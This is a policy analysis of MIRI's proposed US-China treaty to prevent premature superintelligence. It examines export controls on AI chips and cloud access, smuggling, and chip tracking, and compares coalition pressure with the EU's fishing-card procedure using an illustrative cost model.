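*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed fifteen-article treaty that the United States and China would lead. Members would ban any training run (the computation that creates or improves an AI model) of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Training for some models released in 2025 had already exceeded that limit.

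MIRI would enforce this limit through chips, which are easier to track than software because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits.

| Article | Effect on a country outside the agreement |
|---|---|
| I | It may not own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them |
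| VI | Members normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the equipment to make them |
| VII | Inspectors check how members' data centres use their chips, including for foreign customers |
| X | Members may help each other gather intelligence on its AI projects |
| XII | Members may act against it, in the last resort by force, on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence |
| XV | A member that leaves must first give up its large chip clusters, and then counts as an outsider |

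Article VI sets a "presumption of denial" for sales to non-members, so officials would refuse unless they had a strong reason to agree. Chip sales between members have a presumption of approval. Even members would need the agreement of both the United States and China to buy chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build its own chip industry and then leave.

Under the same article, members could sell advanced ordinary computer chips to a non-party only with authorisation from the agreement's technical body. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better as advanced, which includes the processors in modern phones and laptops. The members could therefore disrupt much more than the AI industry of a country that stayed out.

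The proposal is milder on cloud access, since a company in a non-party country could still rent computing power in a member's data centre, where inspectors would check that nobody used it for banned training. Scher and colleagues mention that members could also bar non-parties from renting chips, or even from using AI models over the internet, but leave both steps out of the text.

### The choice between joining and staying out

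A country that joined could buy chips and keep running existing AI models. In return, it would have to accept several duties:

- Within 120 days, it must find every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and bring it into a declared facility open to inspectors.
- It must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval.
- It must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours.
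- It must ban research that could bring superintelligence closer.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab, so inspections could affect countries with no large AI companies.

The treaty's governing council would at first consist only of the United States and China, which could amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves. Other members could only make recommendations. A country leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and then hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

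A country that stayed out would avoid these duties but get no new chips. The chips it already owned would wear out or become obsolete, usually within a few years. In a discussion of the draft, a member of MIRI's team said a country could join and get chips, or stay out and either go without or risk having member countries disrupt its AI work. The team member didn't expect staying out to look attractive, but was assuming that at least some leaders already feared superintelligence.

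### How the coalition would grow

The MIRI Technical Governance Team explains in a post why outsiders matter so much to the plan. MIRI believes one reckless project anywhere could cause a catastrophe, so a pause that covers only cautious countries might let the least cautious take the lead. Researchers could also move abroad, and companies in member states might lobby against membership if foreign rivals could cut corners on safety.

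The coalition would start with the United States and China and would need Taiwan and the Netherlands because of their place in the chip supply chain. Countries that own many AI chips would be the next priority, since an export ban can't take away chips they already have.

The post emphasizes rewards. Members would share computing power for socially useful work, and richer members would give poorer ones money and technical advice. The founders would also pay for much of the monitoring early on, when it costs most, so small countries could join later at lower cost.

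Non-parties would face penalties beyond the loss of chips. Members could ban imports of their AI services and restrict the raw materials their AI industries need. If a country moved toward superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. A country would not face these last measures just for staying out.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to the agreement, which they call a hypothetical scenario:

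1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, start to track chips and share limited information.
2. They set up secure channels and warn each other of large training runs, while other countries begin voluntary disclosures.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them, and more countries make commitments.
4. The agreement takes effect, including the ban on selling chips to non-parties.

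Two later stages cover safety research and, eventually, the safe development of superintelligence. Other countries would therefore have time to take part voluntarily before anyone threatened their chip supply under the treaty.

### Doubts that states would accept these terms

MIRI concedes that governments are not ready for such an agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated in July, in a version published in conference proceedings, that the political will did not yet exist. The US and Chinese governments would have to change their minds before the plan could put pressure on anyone else.

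Online critics of the draft asked why a superpower would give up part of its power to a body when it might never get that power back. If China proposed the agreement, American politicians could accuse it of trying to slow the United States down. Governments that don't fear superintelligence might see the treaty as a power grab by two countries, or as a breach of the international order, because it lets members regulate states that never signed. MIRI's team replied that leaders who were worried enough would see things differently. It also admitted that it had no particular expertise on the withdrawal terms and little confidence in them.

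North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept working on weapons despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their notes on withdrawal. MIRI's post nonetheless presents those sanctions as a good example of how to deal with a country that pursues dangerous technology. Penalties can make a country poorer without changing its policy, which is a weak point in the plan and part of the reason MIRI's draft falls back on force.

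MIRI expects a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other countries. That is plausible if both belong, because countries outside it would have almost nowhere to buy advanced chips. If China stayed out, it could offer those countries its own chips. Chinese chips may be worse, but a government could choose them to avoid admitting foreign inspectors.

The mild rule on cloud access also weakens the threat. A country that wants to use AI but has no plans to build data centres could rent what it needs from members without joining. Members could bar non-parties from the cloud, but they would then lose those customers and the chance to monitor their activity.

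### Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making tools

The United States has had some success getting other suppliers to join its restrictions. In October 2022 it limited exports of chip-making tools to China. It then asked the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies ASML and Tokyo Electron make some of the most important tools, to do the same.

If the two governments refused, the United States could try to restrict their companies directly, which gave it an implied threat. Many foreign machines contain American technology, and this lets the United States claim legal control over their export.

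The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan introduced export controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment that July, and new Dutch licensing rules took effect in September. When the United States extended its own rules to more foreign-made tools in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

American pressure probably explains the timing, since both governments acted within a year of the request. It is less clear that they gave in to a threat, because both are close allies of the United States with their own concerns about China. The Dutch government had also kept ASML's most advanced machines from China since 2019, although the United States had lobbied for that too.

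### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi, chaired by the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). American officials worried that its ties to Chinese companies such as Huawei could give China access to US technology. In October 2023 the United States extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the UAE and many other countries, so G42 needed American approval for the chips it wanted.

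That December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, under an agreement that included security assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

This is the clearest case of a company changing suppliers to keep its access to American chips, and Peng gave much the same reason in public. But Microsoft also offered money and technology, so the threat of losing chips was only part of the bargain. The change also involved just one company with strong ties to its government, while the UAE as a whole kept trading with China.

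### The tiered rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to turn such bargains into a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the AI diffusion rule. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule offered the most advanced American AI models and large clusters of chips to foreign buyers and countries willing to accept certain safety and security measures.

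The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, could get almost none. Most others faced a limit of about 50,000 advanced chips each. According to a White House fact sheet, a government could double its limit by signing an arrangement that brought its export controls, energy policy and technology security closer to those of the United States.

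This was the closest the United States has come to using chips to recruit other governments, but nobody learned whether it would work. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. That month, after protests from companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement but did not say what it would be.

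A government that had rushed to sign an arrangement would have gained little, because the limit it wanted to raise never applied. Other countries may also have learned from the protests that they could do better by lobbying against a chip rule than by meeting its conditions.

### Approvals for the Gulf and for China

The Trump administration preferred separate deals. In May 2025 it announced a partnership with the UAE that included a very large data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE promised to invest in American data centres of at least equal size and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, including protections against chip diversion.

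In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements.

These deals have a fairly clear demand and reward, but the reason for the approvals is unclear. The Gulf states were also offering huge investments, and American officials wanted them to buy from Nvidia instead of Huawei. Outsiders can't tell how much the security promises counted, or whether the buyers would have got the chips without them.

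The United States also loosened its terms for China. It had presumed that it would refuse to license advanced chips for Chinese buyers. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended that presumption for some chips. BIS now considers applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters have to show that American customers have enough chips, have the exported chips tested by an independent party in the United States, and check who the buyers are and who could use the chips remotely.

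These conditions apply to the exporter and its customer. They do not require China's government to change any law or policy, so the January rule gives it little reason to join an agreement.

### US rules in December 2026

Cloud access was a gap in the American controls for years. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a data centre could rent chips to customers in a country even if shipping those chips there required a licence. For example, a Chinese company that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips could rent them from a data centre in Malaysia.

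BIS narrowed this gap with an interim final rule, which applies at once while the agency collects comments. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop buyers from getting round export restrictions by renting chips in third countries.

| Transaction | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selling advanced AI chips to China or Macau | Licence needed; case-by-case review for some chips |
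| Selling them to a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever it is located | Licence needed |
| Selling them to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence needed, except for qualifying American-owned buyers, whose purchases exporters must report |
| Supplying them to a data centre that rents "significant" computing power to Chinese companies | Licence needed above a set limit |

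The requirement in the second row is older than the November rule. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates the requirement to November 2023 and reports that BIS reminded companies of it in May 2026. The last row also covers customers from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also restores licence requirements for several groups of countries that had faced them before.

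BIS put the condition on the chips themselves, rather than declaring that renting them out is an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to rent out more than the permitted amount to such customers. The requirement also applies if the data centre starts doing so later, even if its owner had no part in the original sale.

The limit is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing speed. MIRI's draft rates one H100 at 15,840 units, so the limit can be converted into chips:

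12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758 H100s

The 758 chips are about 47 times as many as the 16 H100s that MIRI would allow outside a monitored facility, and would cost roughly $24 million at 2025 prices. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform 10^24 operations, the level above which they would ban training. If 758 chips worked together equally well, they would take just over two weeks. A Chinese company could therefore train a model that MIRI would prohibit, using a data centre small enough to need no licence under the new rule.

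Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an owner can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between linked buildings. But a customer might still avoid it by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected companies.

The November rule also tightens checks on chip factories. If an unapproved designer orders an advanced processor, the factory must presume it is an AI chip for data centres, and the rule leaves fewer ways to prove otherwise.

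BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule at the same time, including its control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It kept the part that extends its chip controls worldwide to certain chips made abroad with American technology. Without that part, the United States would have much less control over chips made in Taiwan.

### Responses to the November rule

The new licence requirements applied to five countries that hosted or hoped to host large data centres. BIS cited the risk that chips would be diverted. In its announcement, BIS did not list reforms that would free a country from the requirements, nor did it ask any of the five to join an agreement.

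*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, who was no longer Nvidia's chief executive at the time. The rule's timing may therefore reflect politics in Washington more than anything the five governments had recently done.

CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the rule as an attempt to close a loophole used by Chinese firms and raises the question of how it will affect the region's booming data centre industry. In response to the rule, Singapore's government told reporters that it did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws, according to Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026). AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reported that Singapore's ministries were still studying the rule's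 details on 17 November.

It is too early to tell whether any of the five will tighten its own controls to win easier access. In early December, *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026) was still introducing the rule to companies that must comply with it. They can send comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence, or they may be unable to buy more American chips.

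## Applying the card procedure to chips and cloud access, step by step

The United States now requires licences for AI chips bound for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, and it has threatened any country that tolerates evasion of its rules. This is the closest a chip supplier has come to issuing an EU-style card. But the EU also has certificates, a published standard, a period for reform and a way to lift the card. A group of chip suppliers would have to create most of these.

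Designers of AI agreements have mostly drawn on precedents other than the EU's card procedure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes proposals based on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also draws on that treaty, which offers peaceful nuclear technology to countries that accept limits on weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) uses case studies of security agreements and leaves how to handle non-compliance to future work.

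*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes something closer to the card procedure. It discusses bodies that check whether countries follow good practice in finance, aviation and shipping, and mentions that future rules might limit access to powerful AI in countries that govern it badly. No published AI proposal appears to draw on the fishing cards, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

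### Tracking chips after they leave

Customs officers in Rotterdam can refuse fish that arrives without a valid catch certificate. Chip suppliers have a harder job because a customer in a permitted country can pass every check at the time of sale, then ship the chips elsewhere a month later, when the supplier no longer has them.

Trade in chips is in some ways easier to control than trade in fish. Only a few companies make chips, an H100 costs about $31,000 at the prices in MIRI's draft treaty, and a chip's identity, unlike a fillet's, can be verified electronically.

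Even so, smugglers have brought large numbers of chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s. Epoch AI, a research group, combined two estimates, one based on cases in which chips left legal channels and the other on the number of sellers in China and the amounts they sold.

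The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that about a quarter comes to light, partly by comparison with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up about nine tenths of that:

- Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Fortune (2026) reports that the company's cofounder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty.
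- Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap doesn't prove that the rest went to China.

If a few big companies handle most of the smuggling, regulators would do best to check the largest importers first. But big schemes may simply be easier to find.

C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found much smaller amounts in public records. It identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It counted only chips named in the documents, so the true volume is almost certainly higher. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers are getting Nvidia chips into China.

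A regulator can check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a server at a known location contacts the chip, which answers with its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

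If the reply takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or mainland China, but not who is using it.

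CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends such signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It concludes that the system would be affordable and produce useful leads, but has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. CSET also wants one organisation to know where each chip should be, even after several resales. The EU's CATCH database plays roughly this role for fish.

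Congress may soon require some form of tracking through the Chip Security Act, one of three chip bills that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed all three on 3 December.

The American chip industry association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But one of the act's sponsors says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

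Under the act, the Commerce Department could also settle for company statements or periodic audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could hide chips before a scheduled audit. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. A company statement has the same weakness as a catch certificate from a careless flag state, because a company that may be breaking the rules is vouching for itself.

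### Checking cloud customers

For cloud access, the check is on the customer. The American rule of November 2026 requires data centres to find out whether Chinese owners directly or indirectly control the companies they serve. Nvidia has added demands of its own for "neoclouds", specialist companies that rent out AI chips:

- Neoclouds must submit lists of their customers before Nvidia allocates any chips, according to a report relayed by Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.
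- Those outside the United States will have to run Nvidia's tracking software, as Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported on 30 November.

A barred customer can hide behind a company registered elsewhere, just as the owner of a fishing vessel can hide behind a foreign flag. C4ADS found that Megaspeed's ownership network may include people with ties to China. But a cloud company has more chances to notice something odd than a customs officer, who may see a catch certificate only once, because it deals with its customer every day and can monitor how much computing power the customer uses.

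### Refusing to sell instead of refusing to buy

A fishing country under a red card still has its fish and can look for other buyers. A country under a chip ban still has its money but lacks something it needs. The losses are therefore different:

Loss from a fish ban = (fish sold elsewhere × fall in price) + (unsold fish × lost profit)

Loss from a chip ban = (chips replaced × extra cost) + (chips not replaced × benefit beyond their cost)

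The loss from a chip ban can be large at first, because few companies make good substitutes. It shrinks as the country finds other suppliers or builds its own industry.

The two bans also create different lobbies. Under a fish ban, exporters lose money and press their government to reform. A chip ban hurts data centre owners and AI users, but a local chipmaker gains customers and may want the ban to continue.

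China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay, uses three conditions for economic pressure from William Norris, an expert on the subject. The state applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does. The target must have no similar product available at a similar price. The demand must be small enough for the target to accept. The essay argues that American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions in China's case.

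The case of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, supports part of this argument. The United States restricted its sale in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. A government that expects to be cut off again may refuse the goods even when it can buy them. A fishing country seems unlikely to turn down European buyers for the same reason.

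Most countries could not do what China did, and China doesn't yet make enough chips to supply them. Epoch AI's figures imply that by the end of 2025 China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and domestic production. About 220,000 of these were imported H20s, so Huawei and other Chinese makers had supplied at most about a million, less than 5 percent of the computing power of the world's AI chips.

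In its latest quarter before December 2026, Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion in China from less advanced chips. This suggests that Chinese makers could not meet demand even at home.

American policy can also change the supply quickly. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated in March that the relaxed American rule of January 2026 could allow the export of up to a million chips to China. By December Nvidia had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips there, and Congress was close to banning sales of more advanced ones for at least 18 months. A threatened government could reasonably wait to see whether the terms changed again, whereas the EU's basic procedure has stayed the same since 2010.

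Open-weight models weaken a chip ban further. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. A country under a ban would keep every model it had downloaded. Scher and colleagues mention two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which were trained with four to five times the computation their draft treaty would allow. Running such a model takes far less hardware than training it, though a country would still need many chips to serve millions of users.

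A barred country might also pay for access to models from Chinese companies, which already sell them in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. If China led a rival group of suppliers, it could offer chips on condition that the buyer stayed out of the agreement. Countries could also retaliate, as China did in 2025 when it restricted exports of rare earth minerals. China controls roughly 70 percent of the world's supply of these minerals. Members' chip companies would lose sales, although they could sell to other customers as long as demand exceeded supply.

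### Finding a standard

An AI coalition could cite far fewer existing duties than the Commission can. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that a human should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement wasn't binding and didn't cover chips or data centres.

If a country's only fault were that it hadn't joined the agreement, it could do nothing about the warning except join. The coalition could instead choose duties that an outsider can carry out:

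- record every large purchase of AI chips
- require cloud companies to know who owns their customers
- let inspectors visit when chips appear to have moved
- prosecute smugglers

This would be fairer and closer to how the cards work. But a country that could get chips by meeting these duties would have less reason to join, and might never accept a limit on training. The EU doesn't face this conflict, because it isn't recruiting members.

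The American rule sets its own standard. In its summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule, but doesn't explain how much evasion is too much. The United States would be judging Malaysia or Brazil on how well that country helped enforce American law, which is harder to defend than a complaint that it had broken a treaty it had signed.

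### Warning without starting a rush to buy

Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new chip licences, a lower status in the American export system or penalties on individual companies. The Secretary of Commerce can also add countries to the five that already need licences. These threats resemble a yellow card without an action plan. The five countries already named got no such warning, because their licence requirement began at once.

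The MATCH Act, another of the three American chip bills, does include a deadline. It would restrict the sale and servicing of chip-making machines and give partner countries 150 days to bring their export controls into line. The EU, by contrast, has let yellow cards run for more than ten years.

Nobody has measured whether a warning about chips reduces investment. It might reduce investment more than a yellow card does, because a data centre takes years to pay for itself and needs replacement chips during that time. A bank may refuse to lend to a project that could lose its supplier. Nvidia, which had more orders than it could fill in late 2026, could also sell a warned customer's chips to somebody else.

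But a warning could also make the country buy more chips. A government that fears a ban can stockpile several years' worth of chips, whereas fishing companies can't protect themselves from an EU ban by selling ten years' worth of fish in advance. The stockpiled chips would become outdated, but they would still be useful.

Suppliers could prevent this by limiting purchases to the usual amount from the day of the warning. The limit would have to cover orders already placed, and the warning would then be a mild ban. A yellow card avoids this problem because it does not restrict trade.

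### Delivered chips and rented ones

When the EU refuses a country's fish, its exporters start losing sales immediately. A chip ban takes much longer to hurt, because the chips a country already owns keep working. If the country replaces a fifth of its chips every year, even a perfectly enforced ban removes only a fifth of its computing power in the first year.

Suppliers can cut off cloud access within hours, which makes a cloud ban a stronger threat but also a more dangerous one to carry out, because hospitals and banks may depend on the same service. A government that saw a neighbour lose cloud access would probably want to own its chips.

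The difference matters most after a country is let back in. When Thailand loosened its fishing rules six years after the EU lifted Thailand's card, the EU could still threaten the same kind of trade. If a country joined an AI agreement, bought five years' worth of chips and then broke the rules, it would keep those chips despite a new ban. MIRI's draft would make a departing country give up its large clusters, but somebody would have to enforce that requirement.

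Suppliers would have a better threat if they could switch off chips they had already delivered. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests chips that need a licence to keep running, or that deactivate themselves when the owner breaks a limit. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, hardware that can enforce such limits isn't yet good enough for an international agreement. In the meantime, suppliers could rent computing power to a new member for a year or two before selling it large numbers of chips.

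### Limits on exports and limits on imports

The GATT rule against import bans also covers exports, so a chip ban needs an exception just as a fish ban does. The EU can argue that its fish bans fall under the exception for conserving natural resources, but chips aren't a natural resource.

A coalition would probably rely on the security exception in Article XXI. It allows a government to take steps it considers necessary for its essential security in certain situations, including war and other international emergencies. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia decided that it could review whether such an emergency existed. A country that lost access to chips only because it had not signed a treaty could argue that no such emergency existed.

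The United States rejects that kind of review. When China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that the WTO could not judge national security matters. The coalition could also invoke the exception for protecting human life, but it would have to show that it treated countries fairly, as the EU would have to with fish.

Cloud access is a service, so it falls under a different WTO agreement, which mainly protects companies that want to sell services in a foreign market. A country would probably have a weaker complaint if its companies couldn't rent computing power than if they couldn't buy chips.

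One advantage of export limits is that governments have licensed sales of weapons and sensitive technology for decades, and no general rule obliges a country to sell them to everyone. But the EU acts at its own border, while the United States also tries to control what foreign companies do with chips they have already bought. Each supplier country would also need its own export law, whereas one regulation covers all 27 EU members. If one supplier country checked less carefully than the others, buyers would go there, just as importers of suspect fish may choose a port with weaker checks.

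### A country that imports all its chips

Suppose a mid-sized country has no chip industry. It owns the equivalent of 20,000 H100s and rents another 10,000 from cloud companies abroad. The following assumptions are only illustrative:

- Each H100-equivalent is worth $20,000 a year to its users beyond what it costs to buy and run, or to rent.
- Chips last five years, so the country replaces 4,000 a year. It isn't planning to expand.
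- If only chip sales stop, the country can rent abroad instead, at an extra cost of $5,000 per chip a year.
- If only cloud access stops, it can buy more chips, but these take a year to arrive and also cost an extra $5,000 a year each.
- A warning reduces chip purchases by 23 percent, the fall in fish exports that accompanied a yellow card.

Under a chip ban, the country would be short 4,000 chips in the first year, 8,000 in the second and 12,000 in the third, a total of 24,000 chip-years. Renting replacements would cost an extra $120 million over the three years.

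A cloud ban would cost $200 million in the first year, before the new chips arrived, and $50 million in each of the next two years. Under both bans, the country could not replace any of the computing it lost. It would lose 24,000 years of use from its own chips and 30,000 from rented ones. At $20,000 per year of use, the total loss would be $1.08 billion.

Suppose joining also costs $20 million a year for inspections and secure buildings, $40 million once to move the chips into those buildings, and $20 million a year from giving up forbidden training and research. Joining would then cost $160 million over three years.

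The last of these burdens could be greater. Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs of more than 10^22 operations. At the computing speed they estimate, 16 H100s would reach that level in about a week, so even a university laboratory might need permission.

### A country with its own supply

Suppose a second country also owns the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, but its own factories make 3,000 of the 4,000 chips it needs each year. It rents only 2,000 abroad. If it joined, it would have the same costs as the first country, plus $50 million a year for inspections and limits at its chip factories.

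| Cost over three years, US$ million | Imports all its chips | Makes most of its chips |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 28 | 7 |
| Chip ban, cloud access open | 120 | 30 |
| Cloud ban, chip sales open | 300 | 60 |
| Both bans | 1,080 | 240 |
| Joining | 160 | 310 |

A chip ban alone would not persuade a government that considered only these costs to join, even if it imported every chip, because it could rent computing power in the cloud for less than the cost of membership. MIRI's draft would leave that option open. If the coalition also cut off cloud access, the importing country would do much better by joining. The country with its own chip factories would stay out in every case.

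Stockpiling would reduce the importing country's loss, but joining would still cost far less. If the country bought 8,000 extra chips during the warning, the two bans together would cost it about $680 million over three years.

Another supplier could change the result. If the importing country could replace all the missing computing power at an extra cost of $5,000 per chip a year, staying out would cost $270 million. At an extra $2,000, staying out would cost $108 million, and joining would no longer save money.

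Smuggling might provide some of these replacements. Epoch AI says smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. Spread over five years, that markup adds roughly $3,100 to $6,250 a year to the cost of an H100. The country would need 12,000 replacements over three years, less than 2 percent of the number of chips that smugglers are estimated to have brought into China. A small country could therefore get around a ban without a large smuggling network, unless suppliers tracked their chips much better than they do now.

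The cost of joining is the least certain figure, because the example leaves out the value of independence. If the importing country's leaders valued the freedom to train large models at more than $920 million over three years, they would refuse even under both bans. But a country that planned to expand its data centres quickly would lose more than the table shows.

### Whether the fishing experience carries over

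The case for using the cards as a model is strongest for countries like the importer in the example. Thailand changed its laws even though the EU bought only a small share of its fish, and a coalition that included every major chip supplier would control nearly all of such a country's chip supply. The coalition might not need many bans, since the EU has given red cards to fewer than a third of the countries it warned.

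Good conduct would also be easier to check than in fishing. Vietnam has to control about 80,000 boats, while 20,000 AI chips could sit in a handful of large buildings. Some of the first reforms would need little more than a political decision, as in Belize.

A chip ban can also be useful even if it doesn't persuade a country to join the agreement, because without new chips the country would gradually become less able to train large models. By contrast, Cambodia's vessels can still fish after 13 years under an EU ban, as long as somebody else buys the catch.

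The argument against using the card procedure for chips and cloud access is that partial success may not be enough. The EU has put countries under a card 30 times, and 17 of those cases ended with the card lifted. That may be a good result for fishing, because each country that improves its controls can protect some fish. But an agreement to prevent superintelligence could fail because of one capable country outside it, and countries with their own chips would be the hardest to pressure. In fishing, the EU has never given China even a yellow card.

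An AI coalition would also ask governments for a bigger sacrifice than the EU does, because they would have to give up a technology that many of them consider important for their economy and defence. Countries that improve their fishing controls, by contrast, benefit from healthier fish stocks. Governments that didn't share the coalition's fear of superintelligence could see the threat of losing chips or cloud access as a reason to build their own chips sooner.

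This objection is much weaker if the United States and China both belong to the coalition.
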